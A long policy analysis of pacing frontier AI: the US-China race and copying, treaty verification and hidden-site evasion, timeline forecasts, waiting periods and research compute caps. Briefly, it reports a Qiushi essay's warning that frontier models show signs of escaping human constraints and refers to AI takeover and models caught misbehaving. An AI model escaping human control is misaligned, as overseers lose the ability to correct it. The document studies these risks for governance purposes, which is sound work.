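Suppose the United States leads by seven months and both countries are advancing at the same pace. If American developers then halve their pace and Chinese developers keep theirs, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, and China catches up after 14 months. With CAISI's eight-month lead, it would take 16 months. For a lead of L months and a leader that slows to a fraction p of its former pace, the time is

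t = L / (1 − p).

This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The derived part comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, practice tasks bought for reinforcement learning, and the use of American models in research.

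If a share s of China's progress comes from copying, and copying slows in step with the leader, the time becomes

t = L / [(1 − p)(1 − s)].

| Share of progress from copying | Leader at half pace | Leader stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 19 months | 9 months |
| Half | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters | 56 months | 28 months |

The last column probably overstates the delay, because a follower could keep learning from existing American models after the leader stopped. The middle column may understate it, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows. If the benefit of copying shrinks in proportion to the gap, a follower that initially gets half its progress from copying never quite catches a leader moving at half pace. After 28 months it is still about one month behind.

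Nobody has a good measurement of s. The essay *America First* argues that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, but that Chinese laboratories also pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It also argues that slowing American development would probably still slow progress on open models elsewhere. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much copying helped. Moonshot had about an eighth as many alleged exchanges as Alibaba and still produced Kimi K3, though Anthropic's counts for the two companies cover different periods.

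American companies could slow down more safely if they first stopped Chinese companies from copying their work. If half of China's progress came from copying, and American companies blocked all of it while halving their own pace, both countries would advance equally fast and the lead would stay the same. Losing access to overseas chips could also slow Chinese companies. If Moonshot released models half as often, with the same improvement in each, its pace would halve.

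### The case that China would take the lead

If American companies stopped completely, they could lose a seven-month lead before solving any of the problems they stopped to work on. They would also have no lead left for later, when the systems might be more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead so it could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the critical moment. On this view, slowing now would waste time that will be more valuable later.

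Self-improvement strengthens this argument, because the first country to automate AI research might keep a lead that others could not close. If that country were China, the United States would have to rely on the Chinese government's judgement about safety and on its restraint in using the technology.

Chinese sources partly support this fear. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence.

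American policy documents are at least as competitive as Chinese ones. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration aims for "global AI dominance". A Chinese official could use these documents to make the same case against slowing down.

### The case that China has other aims

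*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that the nuclear powers used in their arms race. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The paper warns that China may start racing if that story becomes widely accepted.

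Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means catching up in chip production while concentrating on putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but none for building superintelligence.

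Chinese officials have also begun to discuss loss of control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026).

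These texts make cooperation more plausible, but neither commits China to a slower pace. Warnings about the frontier also suit a country that is behind, since it would gain if the leader stopped. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to keep advancing. Z.AI's investors, for example, are paying for future growth. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in January and $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of its GLM-5.2 model.

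The "fast follow" argument gives a reason to think that China would not speed up if the United States slowed down, but it does not show that China would slow down too. Even if China has no interest in superintelligence, it could catch up with a slower United States by continuing at its current pace.

No one has tested whether China would reciprocate a US pause. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed, he would also have the United States try to slow China down. A pause could persuade Chinese leaders that the danger is real, or they could treat it as a chance to catch up. The Chinese Communist Party's concern for its own control is a reason to expect some interest in a deal, because an AI system that escaped its developers would threaten the Party too.

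### The summits of September and November 2026

After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other, the channel could help the two governments tell whether the attack was accidental or deliberate.

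Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

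After President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments made a narrower promise in their published accounts of the meeting: that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding goes further, but China could deny having agreed to it.

None of these results limits training, computing power or the pace of development. The United States tightened its chip rules in the same month as the Shenzhen talks. The tighter rules could give China a reason to negotiate for looser ones, but they could also convince Chinese leaders that Washington wants to hold China back whatever they agree to.

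### Checking a treaty

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop the advance of general AI, possibly for decades. Lifland names this proposal as one of two models for a deal.

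The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. These limits are so low that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would have been illegal, since it used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Countries could keep using the models they already had.

Inspectors would begin by counting advanced AI chips. Only a few companies make them, so governments could track new ones from the factory. Finding chips already sold would be harder and would require combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Smuggled chips have no reliable records, and the United States knows less about Huawei's output than about Nvidia's.

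A small hidden site could be enough to break such a strict limit. About 640 H100s running at half their maximum speed could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in six months. They would cost around $20 million and draw about a megawatt, too little to stand out in a satellite photograph or on a national power grid.

To close this gap, Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Anyone who wanted to train faster would have to hide more chips or link several small groups.

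Inspectors in a data centre can confirm that the registered chips are there, but they would also have to tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because much of the training time goes to running a model to produce attempts at a task, which looks much like running a finished model. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do the checking eventually, and inspectors to have continuous physical access until those devices exist. Either country might fear that inspectors would steal model weights or see military work.

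Better methods would weaken a fixed limit even if nobody cheated. Multiplied together, Patel and Han's two figures imply that pretraining became about 44 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025. If that continued, a run just under the limit would produce a much stronger model six years later. The proposal would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. This ban would be the hardest part to check, because a researcher can develop an idea with few chips, and inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

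Both governments would also have to deal with other countries. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose offering other countries access to AI for permitted uses if they join, sanctioning those that refuse, and disrupting dangerous projects if necessary.

A treaty that only slowed the frontier could set its limit much higher, which would make cheating easier to detect. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP in six months would need about 64,000 H100s and draw roughly 100 megawatts, a hundred times as much as the hidden site above. Inspectors could find a site that large even if they missed many small ones. But the limit would have to fall as methods improved, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

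## Forecasts of progress and of the delay each measure would cause

How much time a treaty or a weaker rule needs to buy depends on how fast AI would advance without it. Most published estimates of the delay from a specific measure come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its model forecasts when AI will reach three milestones:

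- An automated coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher fully automates AI research. A company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers and no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work.

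### From computing power to dates

The model measures capability by effective compute, which is the computing power a developer has put into training, adjusted for how efficiently its software used that power. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, a LessWrong post, describes a simplified version that comes down to two equations:

growth of E per year = T × S

growth rate of S = R / S^β

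E is effective compute, T is the computing power used for training each year, and S is the efficiency of the software. R is research effort, which combines experiments, human researchers and AI assistants. The exponent β determines how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Better models add to R, which raises S and makes the next models better. Software progress speeds up only if the added research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

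The researchers also have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They used to extrapolate METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, they now also use AI companies' revenue and, as their preferred measure, coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

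months to an automated coder = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, put today's uplift (u) at 2, the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder (U) at 20, and the doubling time (D) at 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an automated coder in about May 2028.

Small changes to these numbers change the date considerably. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which would cut the wait from 21 months to 13. Their surveys also suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and using both figures would cut the wait to nine months. But a METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

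Three months later the group brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If the total were 1.3, AI's 80% share of the gain would be a speed-up of only about 1.2.

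The update compares several ways of forecasting full automation of AI research:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
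| Staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |

The first date becomes later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. All the authors now think full automation of AI research will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave full research automation only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on recent data from Anthropic.

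### Slower forecasts

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the data show AI research speeding up but cannot show that automated research would quickly produce TED-AI. That step may require data from fields outside AI research, which even a very good researcher would need time to collect.

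He also doubts that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up from 80% to less than half.

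Staff reports of uplift, which reached a factor of 12 in informal polls at Anthropic, may also be too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing power to losing its frontier models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier models, which implies an uplift of about 1.3. But OpenAI asked staff to compare those models with the older GPT-5.2, so that figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

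Other observers take a middle position. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of full research automation in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It came out in February, before the recent speed-up, so its date is probably too late. Its criticism of the AI Futures model is more useful. Changing one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move that model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version of the AI Futures model is less sensitive to this parameter because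 it gives coding uplift the most weight.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for another reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology because they have to build products, change how people work and satisfy safety rules. Their forecast is mainly about AI's effects on the economy, so it could be right even if a laboratory had an automated researcher in 2027. But that system could still be dangerous before most companies had adopted it.

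A shortage of computing power could delay the milestones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if computing power grows half as fast, so do time horizons. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but if it doubled every eight months, it would grow only 2.8-fold. The result assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more computing power, which is the main point in dispute.

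Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect a slowdown. Investors unsure of their returns are likely to spend in stages, waiting to see how each generation of products sells, and larger projects take longer to build.

### The forecasters' record

Most recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Many came from LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to experts, the public and superforecasters (the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events).

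| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
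| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that the advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Progress has also been a little slower than *AI 2027* predicted, at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

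The errors were smaller for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. FrontierMath forecasts went badly wrong only in 2026. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and models reached 72.6%. Their largest error was in cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and models scored 82%.

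Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The project's general record is a reason to take its early dates seriously, but forecasts that move by a year or more can move back. Skill at predicting benchmark scores also does not show that anyone can predict the effect of a rule.

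### Waiting periods

Lifland used the model to estimate the effect of the measures Amodei announced or proposed on November 30. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of a research compute cap. The delays are medians or rough central estimates.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
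| One six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | About a year, for the "intelligence explosion" in general | No separate estimate |

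The pretraining delay has little effect because staff can use the six weeks to find better methods for the postponed run and to keep improving existing models. A waiting period affects research more directly because it limits which models can help with that research.

Each wait still costs less than its length, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days, the old model helps researchers do work that would have taken w/r days with the new one. The time lost is therefore

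w − w/r = w(1 − 1/r).

The table illustrates this with made-up values of r. It shows the days lost in each generation of models.

| Speed-up from the new model, r | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 40 | 60 |

The losses add up over successive models. At r = 1.5, a 14-day wait would cause a loss of two weeks after three generations, the same as Lifland's median for full research automation. The real model is more complicated, because r changes and a delay to one model also delays the next. The formula stops working if new models arrive before the waiting period ends.

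A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is greatly speeding up research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon transform research can accept a rule that they expect to be a small burden. It suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, between when a model finishes training and when companies can use it.

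If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power explains much of Anthropic's speed-up, then r is smaller than the AI Futures Project thinks, waiting periods would delay progress less, and a cap on research computing power would delay it more.

### Research compute caps

Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would force the company to move most of that computing power to serving customers, safety research or other permitted work. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it contributed to capability, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

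*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* calculates how much a cut in research computing power would slow progress. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training runs. If all three fall tenfold, progress at first also slows tenfold, because T in the first equation is a tenth of what it was. It then partly recovers as software continues to improve. Under the two equations, the lasting slowdown is

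N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)),

where k is the factor by which research effort falls. If improvements hardly get more difficult to find, β is near zero and N is close to k. If they get difficult very quickly, N approaches 10. With k = 4 and β = 1, for example, N is about 6.3.

In simulations, a tenfold cut made takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. When the cut came two years before an automated coder, the median was about five times slower. A cut from 64% to 15% is 4.3-fold and, by the same formula, would make progress about three times slower. Six months of development would then take about a year and a half, which roughly fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

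Companies could get around a cap by paying an outside firm to generate training data, or by training on their customers' conversations with existing models. Much research also improves both safety and capability, so an auditor would struggle to classify it. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, and publish the code and results of that research with limited exceptions. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would then be giving it to its rivals.

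*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* suggests combining a hard cap on research computing power with a progressive tax on use below the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that moving computing power into safety research delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from serving customers. In Gan's main example, taking it from serving customers and spending it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

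That comparison holds for a particular limit on how much service customers lose. Still, it suggests that delay is a poor measure of a policy's benefit, because a rule could make AI much safer without changing any of these forecast dates.

### Caps or capability thresholds

Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. IFP, a think tank, favours a similar approach for automated AI research. It would specify in advance which activities are too risky and where the threshold lies. If a company crossed that threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Until then, research could continue at full speed.

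Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against relying on this approach. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to use their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve. A company could then continue dangerous development with official approval. Blocking a model's use would not stop thieves from taking the research behind it, and a rule that took effect only when danger was near might come too late.

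In August, however, *How to pace the US frontier* called a limit on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system, provided governments had time to prepare it. A fixed cap provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. A fixed cap also applies equally to companies that have and have not caught their models misbehaving.

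The two positions are compatible, because Westover is describing how such a system would probably work today. Thresholds become more attractive as the science of testing improves. For now, a cap is easier to audit, because counting chips and hours is easier than judging the probability of a catastrophe. A cap is also harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

Waiting periods are a third option. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland (Lifland's username) and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect later. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December, combines the two. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, the bill would apply from April 1, 2027 to developers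 that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and trained at least one very large model.

### Weaknesses in the delay estimates

A rule can delay a milestone only if it starts in time. If full research automation arrived in February 2027, the earliest date in the November update, SB 27 would start two months too late to delay it. If it arrived in 2032, as METR's simpler model predicted, governments would have years to adjust a cap or waiting period. Uncertainty about the dates therefore adds to the uncertainty in the estimated delays.

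The estimates for research cuts depend most on how fast software is improving now, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. They also depend on how much research slows when experiments have less computing power, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers.

The published estimates of how long caps and waiting periods would delay progress also come from one small group with strong views on policy. Lifland wants a pause, and members of the group advised a co-sponsor of SB 27. Their estimates make Anthropic's voluntary measures look weak and research caps look strong, which fits what they recommend. The reasoning behind the ranking is sound, since a cap cuts research directly and a pretraining delay barely affects it. But an independent model could easily produce different estimates.

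There is almost no experience to check the numbers against. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, and researchers moved most of the computing power freed by the August slowdown to other work. A company under a cap would likewise look for methods that needed fewer experiments. The model includes some loss of research effort, but it cannot cover every way a company might adapt.

Chinese developers provide a rough comparison. They have stayed an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023 with much less computing power, so they must have advanced at about the same pace. That seems hard to reconcile with the model's sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in computing power. But followers can copy from the leader, and the model applies to a company at the frontier with nobody to copy, which is the position American companies would be in under a cap.

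### The chance of a deliberate slowdown

Whether anyone will adopt such measures is a separate question. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, to estimate how long deliberate pacing would delay TED-AI. The panel's eight forecasters gave a 19% chance of a delay of at least a year, counting both voluntary and government measures, as Oscar reported on December 8 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

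The forecasters thought a short delay was much more likely. Some thought the companies' existing measures might already have caused a month's delay. Four of the eight forecasters put the chance that government rules would cause at least a month's delay at 25 to 30%, and the other four put it at 55 to 70%. With so few people, the pooled figure depends heavily on who takes part. If one forecaster raised an estimate by 40 percentage points, a simple average would rise by five.

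Oscar combined the panel's answers with the AI Futures Project's forecasts and found that pacing would delay the median date for TED-AI by seven to nine months. This assumes that pacing is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive. Forecasters who thought government action less likely tended to expect AI to advance sooner, which suggests the estimated delay is too long if AI arrives early. In that case, governments would have less time to pass a law, though they might also be more alarmed.

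Forecasters disagreed about longer delays mainly because of China. They differed on how quickly it would catch up if the United States slowed alone, and on how likely the two countries were to make a deal. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplying those estimates by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

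The forecasters thought state governments were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay. They also thought that getting all the companies near the frontier to slow down might require government action, and that such action would be more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe.
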